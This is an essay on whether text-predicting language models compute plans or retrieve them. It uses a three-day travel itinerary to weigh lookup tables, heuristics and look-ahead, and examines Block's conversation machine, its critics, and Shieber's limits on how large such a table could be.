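# Does a text predictor that writes working plans compute them? Lookup tables, Block's machine and the evidence from neural networks

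## What it would mean to compute a plan rather than retrieve one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and people now use such programs to write plans. A traveller might ask one to plan Friday to Sunday in a coastal city, with one outing a day: the art museum, the castle, and a monastery on an island. The museum is closed on Sunday for a private event, and because of a strike the ferry to the island runs only on Saturday. The castle is open all three days. The model replies that she should see the museum on Friday, take the ferry on Saturday and visit the castle on Sunday. Of the six possible orders, only this one works. Starting with the castle, the obvious choice because it is next to her hotel, would leave only Saturday for both the museum and the island.

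Models can handle requests of this kind, up to a point. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed flights, hotels or attractions from finished itineraries. In one set-up, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made the repairs itself by adding, replacing or deleting items. It repaired 84% of the solvable cases with a single disruption and 67% of those with two or three at once. In *Trip+*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, most of them from the first half of 2026, on minute-by-minute itineraries. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.88 out of 1 for feasibility. When weather, closures or traffic forced a change, it scored 0.90 for giving the right kind of response but only 0.60 for meeting the new demands in its revised plans.

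So the plans often work. What goes on in the model when they do is harder to say.

The training task is simple. The network receives the beginning of a passage and has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). A system trained this way is a text predictor. To produce a reply, a program picks a token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Unless the model first writes out some reasoning, it writes the traveller's itinerary in order, so "museum" appears under Friday before there is any text about Saturday or Sunday. Yet "museum" is the right word for Friday only because of what is shut on the later days.

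Interest in whether text predictors plan owes much to the view that they simulate characters. People with goals wrote most of the training text, so a network that predicts it well must predict what such people would write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a current version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model* and trace it to writing from 2022 onwards. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, in its first phase of training. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They then ask whether an AI assistant's agency lies in this character or elsewhere in the model. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

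Asking where the reasoning about consequences takes place assumes that some does, and there is an argument for that assumption. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs a grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. Similarly, continuing a good travel agent's reply might require doing what a good travel agent does. But a novelist can give a general a brilliant campaign by copying it from a history book, so a good plan in a text doesn't show that the writer worked it out.

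### What counts as planning

Planning is choosing what to do now by representing what would follow from it. Psychologists use the word similarly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines it as simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the best, and includes the logistics of a trip among its examples. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning in a game-playing network: the system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. In the traveller's case, the system would have to represent going to the castle first, represent the result (two outings left and only Saturday for them), and choose the museum for Friday because of that result.

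The narrower term "look-ahead" means using represented future steps or states to choose the present one. "Search" is look-ahead that generates several possible continuations and compares them.

### Five ways to arrive at the same itinerary

The crudest way to produce the traveller's plan is to look up a stored copy. A lookup table pairs each possible input with a finished output and does no other processing; the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds entire conversations this way. Neural networks can also store a lot of information. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of data points, even though the labels were random and there was no rule to discover. If the same strike and the same private event had come up on a travel forum before the model was trained, the model's reply could be plain recall.

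The stored answer could also be for another city. A website might carry an itinerary for a town where the cathedral is shut on the last day and the lake steamer sails only on the middle one. Replacing "cathedral" with "museum" and "lake" with "island" would make that plan fit the new request. Language models can do small-scale copying of this sort. Millière and Buckner, in the second part of their introduction, describe induction heads, components that search the preceding text for a token resembling the current one and raise the probability of whatever came after it. After "the cat sat on the mat", a second "the cat" makes "sat" more likely. Because the earlier token only has to resemble the current one, a pattern can carry over to new material. In this case, whoever wrote the web page did the planning, for a different trip.

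A heuristic needs no earlier itinerary. It is a rule that goes from features of the present situation to an action without representing later steps. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. A network might learn to play forks because of how they look on the board, without working out what happens next. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents heuristics as a way to avoid the effort of planning altogether. One heuristic that works for the traveller is to visit, each day, the open place whose last open day comes soonest. This gives the museum on Friday, the island on Saturday and the castle on Sunday. The rule uses dates from the request and produces the correct plan without ever representing what she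 would do the next day.

It is easy to find a request that defeats the rule. Suppose the ferry runs only on Sunday, the castle is closed on Saturday, and the museum's opening days are unchanged. The rule again picks the museum for Friday, which leaves her nothing to visit on Saturday and makes her choose between the castle and the island on Sunday. The plan that works is the castle on Friday, the museum on Saturday and the island on Sunday. A better rule would handle this case but fail on another, and a network with thousands of such rules might fail so rarely that users would never notice.

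Amortized planning moves the heavy computation into training. A developer runs a real planner on millions of requests, trains a network on the planner's answers, and afterwards uses the network alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the scores that Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, gives to moves. The networks then played without any search program running. Ordinary text predictors may be somewhat similar, since their training text includes a vast number of itineraries, schedules and instructions by people who had thought ahead. But the term describes only where a network's competence came from, not what happens inside the network when it answers. Training on a planner's answers could produce a store of cases, a collection of heuristics, or an internal process that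 looks ahead much as the planner did.

That leaves look-ahead, or search, at the time of answering. The system represents the castle on Friday and the clash over Saturday that would follow, drops that option and tries the museum. This is trivial with three outings, but the work grows fast. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that a sequence of *N* decisions with *K* options at each has *K*<sup>*N*</sup> possible courses, so ten decisions with ten options each give ten billion. Real planners therefore use shortcuts. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one scheme, somewhere between search and habit, that searches a few steps deep and then uses stored estimates of how good the resulting situations are.

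Look-ahead can also take place outside the network. Yuan and colleagues' most successful set-up for multiple disruptions repaired 93% of them. In that set-up, the language model only extracted the requirements from the request, and a conventional constraint solver found the itinerary, so the solver clearly computed a plan. A model that writes out "if she goes to the castle first..." before answering is also fairly clearly computing a plan, provided that the written steps determine the answer. Latent planning is harder to establish because it would take place in the network's internal activity and leave no trace in its text.

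### New to whom?

People often argue for planning from the fact that a request is novel. The word covers at least three different things.

A request can be new to the reader, as it is to the traveller, who has never seen this combination of closures and is impressed. Her surprise is not evidence of what was in the training data, so it excludes none of the five explanations. Millière and Buckner compare this to the case of a student who has found the answer key on the internet. An examiner who does not know about the key will overrate the student.

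If a request was absent from the training data, the model cannot be retrieving a stored answer to it. But absence is difficult to establish when the training text is a large part of the internet. Millière and Buckner observe that a search for matching strings misses paraphrases. They also report evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that the model did much worse on problems that were not in the data. Absence is easier to check in chess, because positions can be matched exactly. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the positions in their main test set also appeared in the training set, mostly from the openings, which leaves about 85% that the network could not have looked up.

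Finally, a request can be so unlike the training data that no stored case would work, even with its details changed. The traveller's problem probably isn't new in this sense. Apart from the names, it depends only on which of three days each of three places is open. Each place has seven possible combinations of one or more open days, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 patterns, and a large collection of text could easily contain an example of every one. Solving a problem that was new in this sense would be evidence against the predictor having swapped details into a stored plan. But identifying such a problem requires a measure of similarity between problems, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Solving it still wouldn't show that the predictor looked ahead, since a good heuristic also works on new problems.

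### Guarantee and evidence

The claim that competent text guarantees planning is easily confused with the weaker claim that it is good evidence of planning. A single conceivable counterexample disproves the guarantee, even if nobody could ever build it. Competent text could still be good evidence of planning, just as wet streets are good evidence of rain although someone could have hosed them down. Millière and Buckner accordingly treat the suggestion that language models are giant lookup tables as a null hypothesis, the default explanation until data refute it. They think the data do refute it, because models blend patterns from their training into new outputs. But blending patterns is very different from looking ahead, so this evidence doesn't establish that the models plan.

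How strongly a correct plan supports look-ahead depends on the rival explanation. Suppose a system that looks ahead would answer requests like the traveller's correctly nine times in ten. The rule about last open days always gives the right answer to her first request, so a correct answer there slightly favours the rule, multiplying the odds of look-ahead against it by 0.9. The rule always fails on the second request, so one correct answer is enough to discard it. If the rival is a system that picks one of the six orders at random, a correct answer to either request multiplies the odds of look-ahead by 0.9 ÷ ⅙, or 5.4. A few requests on which particular shortcuts fail can therefore be better evidence than thousands on which they work.

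Researchers who study human planning have the same difficulty, because they infer a process they can't observe mainly from people's choices. In the two-step task, a standard experiment, a person's first choice leads by chance to one of several second choices, which may bring a reward. Researchers treated one pattern of responses to rewards after unlikely transitions as a sign of planning. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, others have since argued that a more sophisticated form of learning from past rewards could produce the same pattern without simulating the future.

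### Probes and interventions

Researchers can look inside a neural network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. They might train one to predict, just before the model writes the line for Friday, which outing it will give for Sunday. Success would show only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the point with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs even though the task requires no planning.

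An intervention goes further by changing the network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, researchers save the activity from one input and copy part of it into a run on another. If activity copied from "The capital of France is" makes the network answer "Paris" when the question is about Germany, that activity carried information the network uses. For the traveller's itinerary, the telling experiment would be to erase whatever represents "castle on Sunday" before the model writes Friday's line. If "castle" then becomes more probable for Friday, the later step was helping to determine the earlier one. If only Sunday's line changes, the network held Sunday's destination in advance but did not use it to choose Friday's. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that is merely compatible with planning, which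 probes can find, from the places in a network where planning is causally active, which only interventions can establish. However, interfering with a network can degrade its output in ways unrelated to the hypothesis, so a convincing experiment must also show that changes of similar size elsewhere in the network do not affect Friday's line.

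## Block's conversation machine and what it proves

If good conversation were enough to settle what goes on inside a machine, nobody would need probes or interventions. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes the best-known proposal for judging machines by conversation. It replaces the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. A computer passes this test, now called the Turing test, if interrogators can't reliably pick it out.

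Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that could pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. In the opening pages of *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited, they imagined a designer fixing a response in advance for every input the machine could receive. The machine would find each reply in a "dictionary", taking the earlier conversation into account. They thought this was not what anyone ordinarily means by thinking, and wrote that a definition of thinking must concern "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses" (quoted in McDermott 2013, *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*).

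They did nothing more with the idea. Philosophers usually credit it to Ned Block, who sketched a version in 1978 while arguing about something else and developed it fully in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. The philosopher Stephen White came up with it independently a year later. By 1993 the machine had the nickname Blockhead.

### The definition Block attacks

Block wanted to refute a view of intelligence, and he first repaired the view so that refuting it would be worth something.

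A test of intelligence that relies on a human judge is a poor starting point, because people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words, so anyone who types "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock question about fathers. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block recalls refereeing a 1991 contest in Boston where five of the ten judges mistook a variant of ELIZA for a human.

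So he removed the judge, and on the repaired view intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to a sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be ready for everything somebody could ask, not only the questions they happen to ask. Block chose the word "capacity" to allow for intelligent people who are paralysed or play dumb. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, so even a dull person counts. He doubted that anybody could define "sensible" without mentioning minds, but he let his opponents assume it.

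A view like this is behaviourist, because it makes intelligence depend only on what a system does or could do. Block defends the opposite view, which he calls psychologism. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every actual or possible situation, and one could still be intelligent and the other not, because they process their inputs differently.

### A list of conversations, then a tree

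People can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so an hour-long conversation has a finite number of possible transcripts. Most are gibberish. Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers who keep only the transcripts in which the second party makes sense throughout. The first party is the person at the keyboard, who can type anything, so their side needn't make sense.

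The machine stores the transcripts that the team kept. When the person types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored transcripts that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the transcripts that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. The machine always finds a match, because the stored transcripts include a sensible answer to every remark at every stage.

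In the tree version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark. Below each reply they list everything the questioner could type next, and they write one reply to each of those that fits the conversation so far. A conversation is a path down the tree. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bubbles, whose strange nephew has brought her to a teletype room to answer questions. If the questioner types "Explain general relativity", the stored reply is "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."

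The tree needs less storage than the list. In a language with only three sentences, a four-turn conversation has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible transcripts, and the list would have to contain every sensible one. The tree needs twelve stored replies, one for each of the person's three possible openings and one for each of the nine possible sequences of two sentences from the person.

McDermott shows that the two versions are equivalent. If there is one reply for each situation, the person's remarks alone determine the path, so a table can pair everything the person has typed so far with what the machine should print next. He also adds timing, which Block left out. An aunt would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine didn't. Each reply therefore needs a stored schedule for printing its characters, including an initial pause for "thinking".

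Part of the tree would cover the traveller's trip to the museum, castle and island. R stands for her original request, in which the museum is shut on Sunday and the ferry runs only on Saturday. A few of the entries might look like this.

| What she has typed so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| R | Museum on Friday, island on Saturday, castle on Sunday. |
| R, then "Why not the castle first?" | That would leave only Saturday for both the museum and the island. |
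| R, then "The ferry has moved to Sunday and the castle is shut on Saturday" | Then see the castle on Friday, the museum on Saturday and the island on Sunday. |
| R, then "The ferry has moved to Sunday and the castle is open only on Sunday" | You can't fit in all three. Which would you rather see on Sunday, the castle or the island? |

The machine only compared the characters she typed with the stored ones, went to the entry that matched and printed what was there, though she would think that it had replanned. It didn't check whether the old plan worked with the new ferry times. Even the explanation in the second row, which describes a consequence of going to the castle first, is a stored sentence, written by a programmer who had worked out that consequence in advance.

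Somebody who tampered with the machine would soon notice that it wasn't working anything out. In a system that derives plans from a record of when the ferry runs, changing that record changes every plan that depends on the ferry. The tree has no such record and stores each reply separately, so a typing mistake in the third row would spoil the conversations that pass through it and leave the fourth row unchanged.

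The same method would work for a body. Eyes that pass on grids of black and white dots can send only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and Block sees no reason why an intelligent creature couldn't have eyes like that. Programmers could then, in principle, list every input its senses could receive. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a version that runs on spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible state of the body's senses with a signal to its muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. With the right sheets, the body would walk to the ferry terminal, reach a locked gate and turn back towards the museum, although no part of the system ever represented a later stage of the trip.

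### The argument and the ways to resist it

Block's verdict is that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument against the behaviourist definition runs as follows.

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence.
2. The conversation machine is logically possible, and it would have that capacity.
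3. The machine would lack intelligence.
4. So intelligence is not the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

The argument for psychologism needs a further step. An intelligent person could have the same capacity as the machine, and if the two behave alike, the difference in intelligence must come from how they produce their behaviour. Block admits that he has not quite shown this, because a machine that always replies sensibly need not reply exactly as any real person would. To repair the argument, he has the programmers use a psychological or physiological theory of his aunt to decide what she would say at every point, and store those replies.

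The machine would be far too large to build, but the argument requires only that it can be described without contradiction. If intelligence were simply the capacity to pass such a test, something unintelligent that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and could not exist under any laws of physics.

The machine also does more than pass on other people's answers, as a two-way radio does. A radio gives sensible replies only because a clever person at the other end hears the question and answers it, so we don't credit the radio itself with a capacity to reply. The machine's programmers finished their work before the traveller sat down, and it responds to her questions without them.

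According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a defender of the definition can perhaps reply only by denying that the machine is logically possible or by granting that it is intelligent. There is a case for granting it, since the machine does process information, and one could hold that this, together with its behaviour, is enough for some level of intelligence. Pelczar goes further and defends input-output functionalism about cognition, the view that any system whose outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do has the same cognitive properties as you, whatever happens in between. McDermott defends the table on different grounds, arguing that it could be an optimised form of an intelligent program.

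The premise that these philosophers dispute is much easier to defend for planning than for intelligence. Reasonable people can disagree about whether intelligence depends on processing, but planning is by definition a way of processing information, and anyone can check that the tree contains no such process. Pelczar could still call what the spreadsheets do "planning", but he would be using the word differently, not disagreeing with Block about what happens in the spreadsheets. It follows that success on any number of planning requests does not logically guarantee that a planner is at work.

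### Programmers, grandmasters and accidents

Block credits the string-searching machine's wit to its programmers, but he doesn't claim that every program's intelligence belongs to the people who wrote it. If programmers equip a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's even though the parents had a lot to do with it. But when the string-searching machine makes a pun, someone on the team had already thought of that very pun as a reply to that very conversation, and a colleague could say how clever that programmer was to come up with it. The constraint solver that Yuan and colleagues used to repair itineraries has a general method, so its programmers didn't need to think about any particular trip.

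A simpler objection is that the machine couldn't discuss last week's news. Block answers that ignorance of current events is no sign of stupidity, and that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for twenty-five years. This matters for planning because new circumstances won't catch out the table if the person describes them. The tree has an entry for a ferry strike that began after the programmers finished, since "there is a ferry strike" is one of the things a person could type. The machine couldn't find out about the strike for itself, but a travel agent locked in a room couldn't either.

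Another objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". People call things intelligent because of what they can do, the objection goes, and Block adds a condition about what goes on inside them.

Block answers with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and continues this way until the games end. His play looks brilliant, and he is certain to score one point out of two, because he either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. Jones got the method from a comic book. (Georges Rey, one of the philosophers who suggested the example to Block, told him that it really happened.) Anyone who learns what Jones is doing will stop calling him a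 genius without adopting a new definition of genius, because the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.

Block supports this with Hilary Putnam's point about words for natural kinds. A lump can have all the usual marks of gold and turn out not to be gold, and the chemist who says so hasn't changed the meaning of "gold".

The chess story applies even better to planning than to intelligence, because each of Jones's moves may come from deep look-ahead that he didn't do himself. But the story doesn't quite match the conversation machine. The grandmasters think during the game about the current position, which makes Jones more like the two-way radio, whereas the machine's programmers did their thinking in advance, about a situation that might never arise.

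Block says the machine is unintelligent because its processing is "of the most elementary sort", not because it echoes its programmers. In a note, he argues that it would be exactly as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape of every sensible conversation, with no programmers involved.

This note changes how to read Block's answer about programmers. There he separated a machine's own intelligence from its makers' by asking whether somebody had thought of the reply in advance. Nobody thought of the accidental machine's replies, so that can't be the underlying reason he denies it intelligence. A table's history explains why its replies are good, but if the table is an accident, even that explanation is missing. An accidental table would print the traveller a correct itinerary that no one had ever worked out. Conversely, as with amortized planning, a system could owe its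 abilities entirely to other people's recorded plans and still look ahead when it answers.

Block agrees that it would be chauvinism to call processing unintelligent just because it is unlike ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and whose minds turn out to run on quite different engineering principles. It would be absurd to deny that they are intelligent. He objects to the machine because its processing lacks a certain "richness", perhaps the application of general principles of learning and problem solving. He regrets that he can't say more exactly what richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to, since one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition. We can be more exact about planning, where the machine lacks any representation of what would happen if she went to the castle first.

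Block isn't sure what he would say if psychologists discovered that human beings are machines of this kind. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Likewise, Block can admit that string-searchers are intelligent if "intelligent" refers to whatever processing humans do and that processing is string-searching, but he doesn't believe it is. If people did find all their holiday plans in a table, the natural conclusion would be that they don't plan.

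An imaginary critic asks Block how he can be so sure that people don't look up their replies as his machine does. Block answers that readers will easily think of replies to his arguments, and that it would be silly to suppose someone long ago recorded those arguments and replies and put them in the readers' brains. Common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology both count against that idea. The developers of a language model can't dismiss the same idea so easily, because they trained the model on an enormous amount of recorded conversation and argument.

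### Ben-Yami's reply

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He thinks Block's example even supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

For this to work, the machine must behave differently from an intelligent speaker. It does in some ways, but the programmers could remove each difference with more work. The machine has no replies left when its stored conversations run out, but they could prepare for a longer conversation, and people can't go on for ever either. Several judges might detect it by comparing notes, as McDermott observes, because the same table would be behind all their conversations. The programmers could then write a different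 tree for each judge. A machine that only types can't point out the castle from the hotel window, but they could extend the table to a body, as Block proposes.

A critic might object that printing a stored sentence isn't telling anybody anything, however well the sentence fits. That may be right, but the travel agent and the machine produce the same words in the same circumstances. If only her sentence is advice, the reason must be something other than the words, such as how they came about or what else the speaker does. The table can be extended to cover what else the speaker does, and how the words came about is what Block says matters. The objection therefore works only against a machine with a limited repertoire, and Block can always propose a larger one.

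Ben-Yami's emphasis on behaviour is even less plausible when applied to planning. If there is chaos in the travel agent's head when she recommends the museum for Friday, then she isn't planning, however well her recommendations turn out. His emphasis makes more sense for machines that people could actually build. A real table would cover only some requests, so a long enough series of odd ones should include one it doesn't cover. But that would be evidence only about that machine, and Block was arguing about what is possible.

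### Deducing what a planner would say

It is easy to deny that the lookup table is intelligent because it does so little processing. Near the end of his paper, Block turns to machines that do much more, in response to an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers in artificial intelligence had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the computation required. The objection is that the definition of intelligence could simply require a system to produce its sensible replies without such an explosion. Block answers that this requirement is already a condition on the processing, and so concedes his point. He adds that other devices might meet the condition and still not be intelligent.

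One device computes the path of every particle in your body and works out from this what your fingers would type. Another does the same with your neurons. The device closest to a text predictor uses a theory of your psychology. It is a robot that looks and acts like you, with a computer in place of a brain. When someone speaks to it, a component turns the sound into a description. The computer combines this with a description of your mental mechanisms to deduce what you would say, and the robot's body says it. If someone asked you who your favourite philosopher is, for example, you would think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". The robot gives the same answer because its computer has deduced that you would give it.

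Block finds it "hardly obvious" that manipulating descriptions of someone's thinking is itself thinking. He imagines replacing the robot's computer with a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual describing your psychological mechanisms. When the robot is asked a question, the man deduces which noise you would make in answer and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer. It seems to Block that the robot "simulates your thinking your thoughts without itself thinking those thoughts".

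Can such a device deduce a planner's answer without doing the planner's work? Suppose its theory describes the psychology of a travel agent instead of yours. According to the theory, she tries each outing on the first day, works out which days would be left for the others, and drops any choice that leads to a clash. The theory doesn't contain the answer to the traveller's request, so the computer has to deduce it. It first deduces that if the agent tried the castle on Friday, she would find that the museum and the island both need Saturday. From this it deduces that she would drop the castle. It then deduces that she would try the museum, find no clash and recommend it.

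Every line of this derivation is about the agent's thoughts and only indirectly about the trip. But the lines include the consequences of going to the castle first, and the robot's answer depends on them. If the computer wrongly deduced that the agent would find the museum open on Sunday, the robot might well recommend the castle for Friday. Representations of what would follow from each choice determined the robot's choice, so a plan has been computed. Whether the planning is the robot's or only the simulated agent's doesn't affect whether the computation took place.

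Not every theory of the agent would make the computer do this. Suppose she adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, which takes 99 additions. Someone can predict her answer, 5,050, without doing any of them, by multiplying 100 by 101 and dividing by two. A predictor can skip the agent's steps whenever there is a shorter route to the same result. For three outings over three days, one such route is a theory that lists her answer for each of the 343 patterns of open days, which would turn the device back into a lookup table. Or the theory could consist of the rule about last open days, a heuristic that would predict her answer wrongly when the ferry moved to Sunday and the castle closed on Saturday.

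Whether the computer has to work through the agent's reasoning depends on the theory and the problem. It does if the theory describes how she reasons and offers no shortcut to her conclusion. If the theory describes only her habits, the computer may have much less to do, but it will make mistakes when her reasoning would have departed from those habits. Block's description of the device leaves both possibilities open.

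Block's own question was about thought in general, and functionalists can answer it directly. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Noticing the clash causes the agent to drop the castle, and in the device a description of her noticing the clash leads to a description of her dropping the castle. If the whole pattern of causes matches, a functionalist will say that the device is thinking, whatever its states are made of. What Pelczar calls mainstream functionalism treats the detailed organisation of the processing as essential, so its supporters can hold that a faithful simulation has a mind and the lookup table does not.

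In a note, Block accepts that some systems in which little people shuffle symbols are intelligent. He claims that we are justified in calling this one unintelligent because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. His conclusion depends on this claim, which he says he can't defend there. A computer that stepped through descriptions of the agent's mental states in order, each producing the next, would seem to mirror those relations quite closely, while one that reached her final answer by some roundabout proof might not.

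Block doesn't put much weight on the man with the manual either. The philosopher William Lycan had answered an earlier example of Block's, a robot controlled by an army of people, by asking readers to imagine themselves shrunk to the size of a molecule inside somebody's sensory cortex. The molecules bouncing around them wouldn't look like an experience either. Block thinks he can avoid this objection by using a single little man instead of an army, but he concedes that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. The man's ignorance is no great obstacle to planning anyway, since an adding machine can add without understanding numbers.

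Block writes that "this part of my case will have to remain incomplete", so his proof rests on the lookup table alone. That is enough, because the proof needs only one counterexample. But a text predictor has at least as much in common with the device that deduces what a person would say, and Block doesn't prove that this device lacks thinking or planning.

### What follows for planning

A system can give competent answers without planning. Block's conversation machine would give the traveller a correct itinerary, revise it when the ferry schedule changed and explain why the old order no longer worked, all without representing the consequences of anything.

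McDermott complains that Block's argument has left many readers with a stronger conclusion, that passing the Turing test is no evidence of intelligence at all. The argument doesn't support that conclusion, and Block himself remarks that performance is evidence for competence, by which he means the underlying mental ability. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, notes that Turing offered a criterion for thinking and expressly declined to give a definition. A criterion needs to work only in the actual world, while a definition has to hold in every possible world, including one with room for the table.

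The strength of the evidence remains an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats success in Turing's game as a matter of degree, with many long conversations against skilled and varied opponents counting for far more than a single short one. The same should apply to itineraries. But we can't infer from a machine that is only logically possible how often something other than planning produces good itineraries.

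## How large the table would be and what small networks do instead

Whether a real machine could work like Block's depends mainly on how large its table would have to be. Each sentence a questioner can add multiplies the number of possible conversations, so a table that covers them all soon becomes too large for any possible memory. A machine that answers well in more conversations than its memory could hold must be doing something other than looking up finished answers, though it needn't be planning.

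### Counting conversations

Block estimates the table's size as part of an objection to his own argument. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical twenty-word English sentences. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of these make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, compared with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

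The tree version of the machine is smaller. If the questioner types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree needs about 10<sup>750</sup> replies. Halving the exponent still leaves an enormous number, and the true figure would be higher because the questioner may also type nonsense.

Even for much shorter conversations, the table would be too large to build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10<sup>400</sup> of them, and a table with a 100-word reply to each would take about 10<sup>403</sup> bits.

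### How long a table could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a conversation a table could handle if it used all the storage that physics allows. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he put the answer at less than a minute. He made the calculation more exact in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014).

It compares two quantities. One is the number of different things the questioner could have said after *t* seconds. If speech carries *β* bits of information per second, this is about 2<sup>*βt*</sup>. The other is the number of bits the table can hold. Shieber measures the table's radius, *r*, in light-seconds (light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second). If a sphere with a radius of one light-second holds *α* bits, the table holds *αr*<sup>3</sup>. Everything the questioner could have said needs an entry of at least one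 bit, so the table runs out when 2<sup>*βt*</sup> reaches *αr*<sup>3</sup>. Solving for *t* gives Shieber's formula with *k* = 1:

*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*αr*<sup>3</sup>) ÷ (*kβ*)

Here *k* is the number of half-rounds of communication, each a message in one direction, and *t* is the time available for each.

Shieber's assumptions favour the table. He lets it store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, which makes *α* about 4.8 × 10<sup>131</sup>. For speech he assumes 200 words a minute and five bits per word, or 16.7 bits per second. Five bits is low because the letters of an English word are fairly predictable from what came before, and fewer bits per word mean fewer entries in the table.

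For the universe, he takes a radius of half the distance light could have covered since the Big Bang, about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> light-seconds. The table then holds about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. Its base-2 logarithm is 610, and 610 ÷ 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds, or about 120 words. If the universe were ten times older, its volume would be a thousand times greater, but this would add only ten to the logarithm and raise the result to 37.2 seconds.

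A table of that size would be useless anyway, because most of its replies would be billions of light years from the questioner. To arrive during a 36.5-second test, a reply must be stored within 36.5 light-seconds, and a table with that radius can cover a test of only 27.2 seconds. Reducing the radius to 27.2 light-seconds lowers the limit to 27.1 seconds, and repeating the calculation hardly changes it. Smaller tables can cover tests almost as long, unless we assume a realistic storage density.

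| Size of the table | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring the time signals take | 36.6 seconds |
| As far as one signal can travel during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| The Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, with a terabit in each cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The traveller could say about nineteen words in 5.6 seconds, too few to finish describing the ferry strike. The tree has to branch only for what the questioner says, so the conversation could last about twice as long if the machine did half the talking. Even then, the 27-second table would cover less than a minute.

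However, one successful conversation doesn't show that a machine can handle all the others, because a table that happened to hold the right few hundred words would have been enough. Shieber compares the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If most of a large number of darts land in the red, the red area is probably large. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will succeed in more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand.

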